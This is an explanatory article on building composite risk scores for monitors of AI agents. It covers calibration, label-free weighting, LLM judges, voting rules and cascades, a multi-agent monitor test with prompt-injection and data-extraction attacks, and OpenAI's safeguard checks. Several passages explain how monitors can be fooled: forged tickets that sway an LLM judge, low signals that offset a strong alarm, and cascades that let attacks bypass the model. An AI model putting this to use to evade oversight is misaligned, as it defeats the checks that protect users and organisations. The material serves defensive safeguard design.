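A logistic score is also easier to explain than a tree model's score to a reviewer or to someone appealing a decision, because each signal adds a definite amount to the log odds, as in the table for the spreadsheet. People often explain tree models with Shapley values, which average a signal's effect over every order in which the signals could have been added. The result is a similar list of contributions, but when signals overlap, how much of the score each one gets is partly a convention.

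The Whisper experiments suggest that boosted trees are better suited to raw text features, while logistic regression is enough for combining finished scores. On the raw features, boosted trees reached an F1 of 62.8%, compared with 48.7% for logistic regression. To combine the two finished scores, Jasiński and colleagues also tried a decision tree and a random forest (an average of many trees), but neither improved on the F1 of logistic regression. This is a single dataset, but the pattern makes sense because the detectors had already accounted for most of the interactions, leaving little for a complicated combiner to find.

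### What the Super Learner theorem guarantees

Stacking has a mathematical guarantee behind it, though a conditional one. van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007), in *Super Learner*, analysed a version with the same steps as above. They proved that, for any δ above zero,

excess error of the fitted combination ≤ (1 + δ) × excess error of the best combination + C(δ) × V × log(n) / n

where n is the number of cases, V is the number of folds and C(δ) is a constant that depends on δ. Both errors are expected values. For a yes-or-no outcome, the excess error is the average squared distance between the score and the true probability of harm. The best combination is the one that somebody who already knew the true probabilities would choose from the same family, for example from all weighted sums of the detectors.

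As n grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so with enough data the fitted combination does about as well as the best one in its family. A family of weighted sums includes each detector on its own (a weight of 1 for that detector and 0 for the rest), so in the long run stacking should do no worse than the best single signal. This answers one worry raised by Dawes's bankruptcy example, in which a single ratio beat the regression models.

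The proof assumes that the cases are independent draws from one unchanging population, that outcomes stay within fixed limits, and that the number of candidate combinations does not grow too fast with n. Attackers who adapt to the safeguard violate the first assumption, and so do long runs of sessions from the same account.

The guarantee is also weak when harm is rare. With 10,000 cases, five folds and C(δ) set to 1 for illustration, the last term is about 0.005. At a base rate of 0.1%, a score that ignores every signal and gives each action a probability of 0.001 has an excess error of at most 0.001. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that the fitted combination is worse than using no signals at all. With a million cases the term falls to 0.00007, well below 0.001, and the guarantee starts to be informative.

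The method can do well long before that. In each of four simulations with 200 training cases, it matched or beat the best of six prediction methods, and its error across all four was half that of the best single method. It only tied with the best method on records of 442 diabetes patients, but its error was 13% lower on 740 HIV samples. As with Whisper, the comparison does not include a plain average.

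In one simulation, three linear methods had nearly the same error, but their fitted weights were −0.73, −0.92 and 0.61. Van der Laan and colleagues warn against using the weights to judge which method is best. As with the duplicated detector, the cause is that very different weights fit about equally well when inputs nearly coincide. In a safeguard, a negative weight would mean that a stronger alarm from one detector lowers the score, which few security teams would want to defend. The paper mentions the option of allowing only positive weights that add up to 1.

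### Making the score a probability

The company's 2% review threshold only makes sense if the final score is a calibrated probability. Logistic regression's output is usually close to calibrated, as long as new cases resemble the training cases. Boosted trees often need an extra calibration step, which the builder should fit on cases that weren't used to train the detectors or the meta-classifier.

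Platt scaling is the simpler way to do this. It passes the score s through an S-shaped curve with two fitted numbers:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

A method that estimates only two numbers can work with a modest number of harmful cases, but its results will be inaccurate if the true relationship has a different shape from the one being fitted.

Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises. Say the builder sorts 4,000 actions by score into four equal groups, and the shares that turn out to be harmful are 0.1%, 0.6%, 0.4% and 3%. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 0.5%. Isotonic regression follows the data more closely, which is a weakness when there is little data. The middle groups contain six and four harmful actions, a difference that could easily be chance.

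Neither method improves the ranking. Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores as long as a is positive, and isotonic regression can change it only by creating ties.

The probabilities can be wrong by a huge margin if the builder trained on an artificial mix of cases. Because harm is rare, people often build a training set that is half harmful and half harmless. A score of 0.9 from such a model means odds of 9:1 in a world where half of all actions are harmful. To correct it, multiply by the ratio of the real prior odds to the training odds:

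real odds = model odds × (real prior odds / training prior odds) = 9 × (1/999) / 1 ≈ 0.009

The real probability of harm is about 0.9%, below the 2% threshold for review. An action would need a score of about 0.95 on the model's original scale to reach that threshold. A company that forgot the correction and reviewed every action that scored above 0.02 would send its reviewers far too many actions.

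The correction assumes that only the proportions differ. If the harmful training cases came from hired testers whose attacks don't resemble real ones, or if the builder chose unusually difficult harmless cases, changing the odds will not fix the score.

### Finding weights with few labels

All of these methods need outcomes, which are often missing, not least because nobody can observe whether a blocked action would have done harm. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a partial solution by estimating how often clinicians made mistakes when nobody knew the right answers. Their method can start by treating the majority opinion on each patient as the truth and calculating each clinician's error rates against it. It then recalculates the probable truth, giving more weight to the clinicians who seem accurate, and uses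 the result to update the error rates. These two steps repeat until the estimates stabilize.

It may seem odd that agreement can reveal accuracy, but a small example shows how. Take three detectors that make independent errors and are each equally accurate on harmful and harmless cases. Let aᵢ be the accuracy of detector i, and let cᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Then for any two of them,

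2 × (share of cases where i and j agree) − 1 = cᵢ × cⱼ

Suppose detectors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products c₁c₂, c₁c₃ and c₂c₃ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and detector 1 is 90% accurate. The same method, which uses no labels, gives accuracies of 80% for detector 2 and 70% for detector 3.

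The square root could also be −0.8, which would mean that all three detectors are wrong more often than right but agree just as often, so the method has to assume that most detectors are better than chance. The assumption that detectors make errors independently matters even more. If detectors 1 and 2 share a blind spot and agree on 85% of cases, while the other figures stay the same, the calculation estimates detector 1's accuracy at 98% and detector 3's at 67%. The method treats shared errors as evidence of accuracy, so it gives extra weight to the overlap that learned weights were supposed to discount.

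*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models. Its system, Weaver, combines 33 models that each judge whether an answer to a maths, science or general-knowledge question is correct. Weaver turns every judgement into a yes or no, drops models that nearly always give the same verdict, and estimates each remaining model's accuracy from how often pairs of models agree. It then combines the votes with Bayes' rule as if they were independent.

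Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver picked one. Across four benchmarks, Weaver's pick was correct 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 68.4% for the first answer. A plain average of ten highly ranked models reached 69.1%, but that comparison overstates Weaver's advantage because the average used a different set of models. When both methods combined the same models, Weaver led by 2.4 to 10.1 percentage points. Learning the weights therefore helped, and unlike the Whisper and Super Learner comparisons, this one included a plain average.

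Ordinary fitting can do badly with few labels. In the same experiments, Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression using labels for 1% of the questions. On the maths benchmark MATH-500, it chose correctly 70.5% of the time, while taking the first answer was correct 78.0% of the time. Naive Bayes, which multiplies likelihood ratios without discounting for overlap, did worse than logistic regression on all three benchmarks they report for that share of labels.

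Weaver still needs five to ten labelled questions per benchmark to estimate the share of correct answers and to set the cut-off between yes and no. With a default cut-off of 0.5, average accuracy was only 79.0%. The researchers also first removed scoring models that did no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions, which takes further labels. They assume that the models' errors are independent, but they found that each additional model helped less and attributed this to biases the models share on hard questions.

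This would be harder for a safeguard. Between 43% and 83% of the answers in these benchmarks were correct, so a handful of labelled questions included plenty of both correct and incorrect answers. If 100 of an agent's 100,000 actions are harmful, a random 1% sample contains one harmful action on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. Agreement between detectors is also less informative when harm is rare. If two independent detectors each catch 90% of the harmful actions and falsely flag 1% of the rest, their flags would overlap on about 81 harmful actions and 10 harmless ones. If a fifth of their false alarms coincide, they would overlap on about 200 harmless actions, and a method that assumes independence would misclassify many of those as harmful.

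The effort may be better spent on labelling mainly the actions that a detector has flagged. Checking every alert from one such detector would take about 91 hours and find 90 harmful actions. Together with a random sample of unflagged actions, these are enough to start fitting a logistic regression on four signals, but they would provide very little information about the ten harmful actions that the detector missed.

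## The case for letting one model weigh all the evidence

Regressions and trees can only use facts that somebody has turned into an input. Supporters of a single model would instead give a capable language model all the evidence, including metadata, history, baseline figures, the content of the action and the instructions behind it, and use its rating as the composite risk score. Setting this up requires no labelled incidents, although choosing a good threshold still does. The main attraction is that the model can account for how one fact changes the meaning of another, even if nobody foresaw the combination.

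### When a high anomaly score is good news

Suppose an IT agent changes 2 passwords in an average session, with a standard deviation of 1.5. At 02:40 one night it changes 42, which gives z = (42 − 2) / 1.5, or about 27. An hour earlier, the head of security had opened a ticket for the agent to immediately change all 42 company passwords that a supplier had leaked.

On most nights that count would be strong evidence of harm. If 5% of harmful sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones include at least 40 changes, the likelihood ratio is 50. Among sessions working on this ticket, perhaps 90% of the harmless ones would reach 40, because the ticket requires it. Only 45% of the harmful ones might, since an attacker in control of the agent would want some leaked passwords to keep working. The ratio is then 0.5, so the same count is mild evidence that the session is harmless. If the agent had changed its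 usual 2 passwords and stopped, z would be 0 even though 40 leaked passwords would still work.

The weighted sum from the spreadsheet example handles this badly. Suppose metadata scores 0.4, history scores 0, the baseline comparison scores its maximum of 1, and a language model that sees only the password changes returns 0.9. The weighted sum is 0.64, so the agent has to wait for a reviewer while the leaked passwords stay valid. A model that also read the ticket could reasonably return 0.1. It could also check the ticket's list against the agent's log and find, for example, that the agent had skipped one administrator's password, which nobody would have built a signal to detect.

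A builder could add an input for "open ticket that calls for mass password changes". But database migrations, departing staff and legal requests for documents would each need their own input, and many such events are too rare for a regression to learn from.

### Turning a judgement into a number

The simplest way to get a number is to ask the model to state one, which takes a single call. Models use the scale unevenly, though. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier research in which stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually on a multiple of five. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of comparisons between similar answers ended in a tie.

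Token probabilities give a finer scale. Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of one), it computes a probability for every token it could write. Asked for a risk rating from 1 to 5, it might give the five digits probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.15. The model would most likely write 4, but the weighted average is 3.55. Calculating this average takes almost no extra computation if the provider discloses the probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models have never disclosed them, Gemini models stopped doing so with 3.0 Pro, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 disclose them only in some configurations. When a model reasons before it answers, the probabilities also may not show how close the decision was, because the reasoning has largely settled the rating before the model writes it.

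Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and using the share of runs in which it calls the action harmful as the score. Ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one and allow only eleven different scores. That is too coarse for a 2% review threshold, because an action that the model would call harmful in 2% of runs has an 82% chance of getting no flags in ten runs. The share also measures how consistent the model is, so it doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes in every run.

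*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence and repeated sampling with a probe on the judge's activations. The judges picked the better of two answers. The table shows the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping verdicts by confidence (0 is perfect).

| Method | Llama 70B, harder test | Qwen 32B, harder test | Llama 70B, easier test | Qwen 32B, easier test |
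|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.131 | 0.108 | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| Majority of ten samples | 0.202 | 0.137 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| Probe | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.067 | 0.106 |

Ten times the computation improved the results little here, although it cut Qwen's error from 0.194 to 0.065 on a test of human preferences. The probe did best on the harder test, whose questions resembled its training data. It was underconfident on the easier test, which differed from that data. Stated confidence looked better on the easier test partly because the judges were usually right, which makes overconfidence hard to detect. A probe also needs access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a model through an API normally can't use one.

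Researchers long preferred token probabilities to stated confidence, but recent results are more mixed. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 for the probability that one answer was better than another, the calibration error was 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. Hsiao found that on subjective tasks, stated confidence held up better than token probabilities for newer GPT models but worse for older ones. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the context in which they read the token probabilities. The gap in calibration error between the two methods shifted by about as much as the gap itself (0.287 against 0.304), which is a reason not to treat the comparison as settled. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that a model can be well calibrated on either measure and poorly on the other, so each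 needs its own test.

All these studies measure confidence in verdicts about text, on tests where both verdicts are common. If 0.1% of an agent's actions are harmful, an average error of 3 percentage points is 30 times the base rate. A company should probably use the raw rating only to rank cases and calibrate it on its own data, so it would still need some labels.

### Clinicians and formulas

Psychologists have argued over a similar choice since 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, defines the two methods. In the clinical method, a person thinks informally about the evidence, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an explicit procedure such as an equation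 produces the prediction. The dispute is about how to combine evidence, so a clinician's impression can still be an input to the equation.

Meehl concluded early on that the evidence strongly favoured statistical prediction, according to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Neither had a clear advantage in the remaining half or so, which is a weaker result than the dispute's reputation suggests. Mechanical prediction is still preferable when the two perform equally well and it costs less to run.

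The few cases in which clinicians beat the formula do not cluster in one field. Grove and Meehl thought that chance explained some of them, and that in others the clinicians had more information than the formula used. The second explanation matters for safeguards, because access to more information is the main argument for using a language model.

Meehl's own example of a justified override is the broken leg. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should drop the formula's prediction, because the injury is easy to verify and makes the trip very unlikely, and broken legs are too rare for the formula to include.

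Most reasons for an override are much weaker than that. If the formula is right 90% of the time and both kinds of error are equally bad, an override improves accuracy only when the formula is more likely wrong than right in that case. The odds that the formula is wrong start at 1 to 9, so the new fact must be more than 9 times as likely to appear when the formula is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg easily meets that threshold, but the professor looking tired does not. An expert who overrides the formula for both will probably do worse than the formula alone. In the password example, a genuine ticket from the head of security is strong evidence like the broken leg, while a polite explanation from the agent is closer to the professor looking tired.

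### Do these results apply to language models?

There are good reasons to expect language models to do better than clinicians did. Models don't get tired, and a company can run one on thousands of past cases and measure its errors before relying on it. A language model with fixed settings even fits the definition of a mechanical procedure. A formula also can't take an email's purpose into account unless something reads the email first.

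But consistency alone may not help much, since Dawes's models of the judges were consistent and still did no better than random weights. The judges' weights were part of the problem, and a language model that overweights vivid details will do so in every case.

A more direct question is how well a model's confidence in its own ability predicts whether it will answer correctly. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks and then checked whether they did. They also asked representative models 20 times per question and used the share of yeses as each model's confidence. They compared this with two outside predictors. One was the average yes-or-no judgement of all the models. The other was a logistic regression on simple features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its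 confidence, such as how often it wrote "maybe", "wait" or "stuck". The table shows how well each predicted correct answers, measured by AUROC.

| Benchmark and model | Own confidence | All models' average | Regression on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| Maths, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Mixed knowledge, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Scientific code, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
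| Olympiad maths, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| Factual recall, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Factual recall, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |

The average of all models beat the model's own confidence in six of seven rows, and the regression beat it in four. So the models' final yes or no sometimes omitted useful information that was in their reasoning, much as the doctors' overall ratings did in the Hodgkin's disease study. The comparison somewhat favours the regression, because it learned from the correct answers to these questions and the models did not.

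Confidence was also least informative on questions where models disagreed, which is where it would be most useful. On factual recall, the difficulty models collectively expected had a correlation of 0.59 with the difficulty they actually had, but only 0.23 on those questions.

Predicting one's own success is a different task from rating somebody else's action, so the study does not show that risk ratings are poor. Several of the models in the table also date from 2024. On maths, Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models often solved the problem before predicting whether they could. They excluded this from their definition of self-knowledge, but it is useful in a safeguard, where the model should work through the case before rating it. The study is better evidence against the narrower practice of letting a model approve an action whenever it reports that it is sure.

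### Wording, coarse scores, manipulation and cost

Small changes to a prompt can move the ratings. Hsiao asked models to judge whether a text was faithful to its source, then added two things to the prompt, a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue both sides before deciding. Calibration error fell from 9.1% to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4, and by smaller or similar amounts for most of the other eight models. Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning. With both additions, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and false cases) rose by 0.7 points on newer models but fell by 1.8 on older ones.

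This is encouraging for prompt writers, but one sentence in a prompt can shift enough scores to make an old threshold wrong. A company can reduce the problem by keeping the prompt and model version fixed and resetting the threshold whenever either changes. It has little power to stop a provider from retiring the model. The prompt can also affect accuracy as well as calibration.

Coarse scores make it hard to match the threshold to the reviewers' capacity. Suppose a company can review 1,000 of its agents' 100,000 actions, and 600 actions score 90 or more while another 2,400 score exactly 85. A threshold of 90 uses only 60% of the reviewers' capacity, while a threshold of 85 gives them three times as many actions as they can review. Direct comparison can recover some of the missing detail. Landesberg tested GPT-5 on 3,662 pairs of answers that it had scored equally although the reference labels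 differed. When GPT-5 compared the two answers side by side, it chose correctly 78.5% of the time. A safeguard handles actions one at a time, so it would have to compare each new action with stored examples, which would require extra calls.

Manipulation is harder to fix. A model that clears the password session on the basis of a ticket will also clear it if the ticket is forged. Software can look up who opened the ticket and pass that to the model in a field the agent cannot edit. The safeguard can also hide the agent's explanations from the model, but the model then loses that context, and the emails and files it must read may still contain instructions aimed at it.

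A successful manipulation does more damage when the score is a single rating. In the spreadsheet example, text that cuts the model's judgement from 0.7 to 0 reduces the weighted sum from 0.62 to 0.34, and the company would still remove the attachment before sending the email. If the model's rating is the whole score, the score falls to 0 and the company sends the spreadsheet.

If the evidence for each action takes 5,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, checking 100,000 actions costs $500, or about $5,000 with ten samples each. Many companies would accept the $500 cost. Delay may matter more, since a check that takes two seconds adds 100 seconds to a 50-step task. The usual solution is a cascade, in which a cheaper detector screens every action and passes only the suspicious ones to the model. However, harmful actions that the detector scores as normal then never reach the model.

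### One rating among several inputs

A compromise is to have the language model read the evidence and return a rating, then combine that rating with metadata, history and the baseline comparison in a weighted sum or a regression. If the company has enough labelled cases, logistic regression can correct for a model that is consistently overconfident. The other signals also break many of the ties that a coarse rating leaves.

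The builder has to decide what information to give the model. Leaving out the session's history reduces double counting, but the model may then miss the context that makes an action suspicious.

Adding a better rating doesn't fully solve the password example. Even when the model has read the ticket and returns 0.1, the baseline comparison still contributes 0.20 and metadata 0.08, so the total is 0.32 and the company restricts the agent. The builder can fix this by asking the model a second, narrower question: how well does a verified instruction explain the unusual volume, from 0 to 1? The formula then uses

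baseline contribution = 0.2 × baseline reading × (1 − explained)

An answer of 0.9 lowers the baseline contribution from 0.20 to 0.02 and the total to 0.14, which is low enough to allow the session. A forged ticket could cause the same reduction, but this question can lower the score by at most 0.2, and the builder can require software to confirm the ticket's author before any reduction applies.

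## The case for keeping the signals separate

Even with that correction, the password formula adds all its signals together, so low readings on some can cancel a high reading on another. Suppose a thief takes over a well-behaved account during office hours and emails out a customer list. A language model reads the attachment and returns 0.95. Metadata, history and the baseline comparison each read 0.05, because nothing else about the account looks odd. The plain average is

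(0.95 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.275

The company allows anything that scores below 0.3, so the list goes out. With the weights from the spreadsheet example, the score would be 0.41, and the company would remove the attachment, but nobody would look into the account.

This is usually called compensation, and it is the main reason some builders refuse to compute a single score. A bigger weight on model judgement helps only that signal. If the weights add up to 1 and no reading exceeds 1, a signal can reach a threshold alone only if its weight is at least as large as the threshold. This company sends actions to a person at a score of 0.6, so at most one of its four signals could trigger that alone. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.25, any of the four could reach it alone, but four unremarkable readings of 0.25 would together reach it too.

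Averaging lets low readings offset a high one too much, because it treats each low reading as strong evidence of safety. Suppose a detector flags 26% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones. When it doesn't flag a message, the likelihood ratio for harm is 0.74 / 0.90, or 0.82. Three independent results like this multiply to 0.56, so they cut the odds of harm by a bit less than half, and most of the evidence from a strong alarm would remain. A score fitted to outcomes can account for this, so compensation between signals is a more serious objection to averages and hand-picked weights than to learned weights.

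### Vetoes, "any", "all" and cascades

A veto lets one signal decide the response regardless of the others. For example, a company could have a person review every email that has a payroll file and an outside recipient. "Flag if any" (logical OR) gives every signal a veto, while "flag if all" (logical AND) flags a case only when every signal is positive. A majority vote falls between the two, since it requires more than half of the signals to be positive.

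The table applies these rules to the earlier example of 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. The text detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The history detector catches 70% and wrongly flags 2%. The two detectors' errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector alone | 90 | 999 | 8% |
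| History detector alone | 70 | 1,998 | 3% |
| Flag if any | 97 | 2,977 | 3% |
| Flag if all | 63 | 20 | 76% |

Compared with the text detector alone, the "any" rule, which flags an action if any detector does, finds 7 more harmful actions but raises 1,978 more false alarms. The "all" rule, which requires every detector to flag the action, removes nearly every false alarm but misses 37 harmful actions. These numbers assume the detectors are independent. Even if they aren't, the "any" rule catches at least as many harmful actions as the best single detector, and the "all" rule never raises more false alarms than the detector with the fewest.

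If an alarm is raised whenever any one signal fires, the false positive rate rises quickly as signals are added. Four independent signals with a false positive rate of 1% each have a combined rate of 3.9%, and 42 such signals have a combined rate of 34%. To keep the combined rate at 1% with four signals, the builder has to hold each to about 0.25%, which requires stricter thresholds that miss more harm.

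A cascade can run a detector that takes little compute first, then pass only the actions it flags to a detector that takes more. The outcome is the same as "all", because an action still needs both flags. Constitutional Classifiers++ works this way: a probe selects the exchanges that a larger classifier examines. If the history detector goes first in the example, the text detector reads only 2,068 actions, but 30 of the harmful ones never reach it. Builders can reduce that loss by making the first detector flag more actions. A cascade can also start with a precise rule that takes little compute, blocks some cases outright and leaves the rest to the second detector, which gives the same outcome as "any".

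### A test on messages between agents

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) tested these policies on a monitor for AI agents that plan trips together over a shared channel. Another language model, Grok 4.7, wrote the 1,000 test messages. Half were attacks: 200 prompt injections, 100 attempts to extract data, 100 hallucinations or attempts to induce them, 50 cases of tool abuse and 50 identity attacks. The 500 harmless messages were deliberately difficult, and some quoted attacks or discussed security flaws.

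The monitor has three detectors:

- four text patterns ("rules") that match phrases such as an order to ignore earlier instructions
- a behavioural check for bursts of messages, repeated probing and abnormal message lengths
- a language model that rates each of the five kinds of attack from 0 to 1, and flags a message at 0.7 for prompt injection or 0.5 for any other kind

Gosmar and Dahl ran two small open models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B, on a laptop. In the table, "any" and "majority" use all three detectors, and "all" requires the rules and the language model to agree. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

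| Model and policy | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 72.2% | 26.0% | 38.2% [33.3–43.4] | 10.0% [7.5–12.6] |
| Gemma alone | 88.0% | 83.8% | 85.9% [83.2–88.5] | 11.4% [8.7–14.5] |
| Gemma, any | 83.3% | 83.8% | 83.5% [80.8–86.2] | 16.8% [13.7–20.2] |
| Gemma, all | 85.0% | 26.0% | 39.8% [34.9–45.0] | 4.6% [2.8–6.7] |
| Gemma, majority | 87.3% | 31.6% | 46.4% [40.7–52.5] | 4.6% [2.8–6.7] |
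| Gemma, cascade | 88.0% | 83.8% | 85.9% [83.2–88.2] | 11.4% [8.7–14.3] |
| Qwen alone | 95.2% | 43.4% | 59.6% [54.6–64.4] | 2.2% [1.0–3.4] |
| Qwen, any | 82.6% | 55.2% | 66.2% [62.1–70.1] | 11.6% [9.1–14.6] |
| Qwen, all | 97.1% | 19.8% | 32.9% [27.9–38.1] | 0.6% [0.0–1.4] |
| Qwen, majority | 97.1% | 19.8% | 32.9% [27.9–38.1] | 0.6% [0.0–1.4] |
| Qwen, cascade | 91.0% | 46.4% | 61.5% [56.4–66.4] | 4.6% [2.9–6.6] |

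With Gemma, flagging whenever any detector fired added 27 false alarms and caught no more attacks. With the more cautious Qwen, it caught 59 more attacks but added 47 false alarms. Whether extra detectors help depends on what the best one already catches.

Requiring Qwen and the rules to agree gave a precision of 97.1%, the highest in the table, but caught only a fifth of the attacks. The rules alone caught 130 of the 500 attacks, so any policy that required their agreement could catch at most 26%. The precision also depends heavily on the test set, in which half the messages were attacks. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, the same rates would flag about 20 harmful and 600 harmless messages in every 100,000, for a precision of 3%. This estimate is rough because the false positive rate is based on only three harmless messages that were flagged by mistake.

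The cascade let two of the four patterns flag messages on their own and sent the remaining messages to the language model. Gosmar and Dahl chose these two as the precise ones before counting any results. With Gemma, the outcome was identical to Gemma alone, and 89 messages skipped a model call of about 9.5 seconds each. With Qwen, the cascade caught 15 more attacks and raised 12 more false alarms. Since 44% of the added flags were wrong, the same share as under "any", the two patterns were not especially precise on messages that Qwen would have let through.

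A better threshold helped Qwen more than any of the policies. Gosmar and Dahl chose new thresholds on half of the conversations and tested them on the other half. Qwen's F1 rose from 56.2% [48.2–64.1] to 79.8% [73.5–85.6], while its false positive rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. Gemma's F1 rose only from 87.6% to 88.5%. A company that adds detectors to a model may just be compensating for a badly set threshold.

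Nearly all these messages stood alone, so the behavioural check had little to analyse. On a separate set of 100 longer conversations, half of them adversarial, the rules caught 23 of the 50 attacks with no false alarms. The behavioural check caught 40, but it also flagged all 25 harmless conversations in which someone had a good reason to repeat a question. Flagging a conversation when either method did ("any") caught all 50 attacks but kept the 25 false alarms. These counts imply that both methods caught the same 13 attacks, so requiring both to agree ("all") would have caught only those. Gosmar and Dahl conclude that the behavioural check should inform the language model or the agent that enforces policy rather than decide alone, which is an argument for combining evidence.

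The main test put the rules at a disadvantage, since the medium and hard attacks mostly avoided the phrases that the rules match, and some harmless messages were written to include them. The rules may do better on ordinary traffic. The study also didn't test a weighted sum or a fitted score, so it can't show whether separate signals work better than a composite.

### Requests and accounts at OpenAI

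OpenAI's safeguards against dangerous biology and hacking keep evidence about a request partly separate from evidence about an account. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI classifies each request to GPT-5 by risk and may hold back a response while it runs more checks. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. It loses access if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. Developers can attach a "safety identifier" to each of their users so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI blocks individuals only for high-confidence violations and says it currently cannot reverse such a block.

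OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, describes a milder response to hacking risk, in which classifiers sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* adds that verified users must still follow its usage policies. OpenAI thus treats a verified identity as a condition for access to certain work. In a weighted sum, it would lower the score for every request, including a plainly malicious one.

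*Cyber Safety* also announced a plan to move "from account-level safety checks to request-level checks in most cases". The change looks partial so far. In June 2026, OpenAI told users of GPT-5.6 that many risky requests in a short time could trigger extra checks on their requests about any subject. By the end of July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* described only checks on individual requests, though that doesn't prove the account-level checks had ended. In late November, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* still allowed OpenAI to suspend a user, or a whole organisation that had not set up safety identifiers, once suspicious activity passed a threshold. OpenAI can also block single requests from organisations whose data it doesn't retain.

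Some account-level checks are worth keeping because an attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. But repeated flags are weaker evidence than they seem when they all come from the same classifier. Suppose a company restricts any account that gets 10 flags in a week. An ordinary user sends 200 requests, of which the classifier wrongly flags 0.1%, so the user almost never gets near the limit. A security engineer also sends 200 legitimate requests, but the classifier mistakes 10% of them for attacks. The engineer gets about 20 flags in a typical week and would reach the limit in more than 99% of weeks. OpenAI expects its checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, but that portion could still include most of one security team's work.

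### Reasons that a person can challenge

People who appeal a decision and people who review it need to know the reason for it. The finance department learns very little from a score of 0.62, but it can check "we have never written to this domain" in a minute. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer building a tool to export a company's own account records asks how to avoid triggering enforcement by accident. This is one unverified account, but the question is reasonable. With separate signals, the answer could be the name of the rule that fired.

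European courts have dealt with this problem in credit scoring. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerned a woman whose loan application a lender refused after a negative report from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret and said its clients made the decisions.

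The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender drew "strongly" on it. Otherwise, the duty to explain would have fallen only on the lender, even though SCHUFA held the explanation. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, and even then there must be safeguards. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result rested on a factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases.

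In a February 2025 case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month, the CJEU added that a company must explain which personal data it used in an automated credit assessment and how it used them (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but telling people how different data would have changed the result may help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

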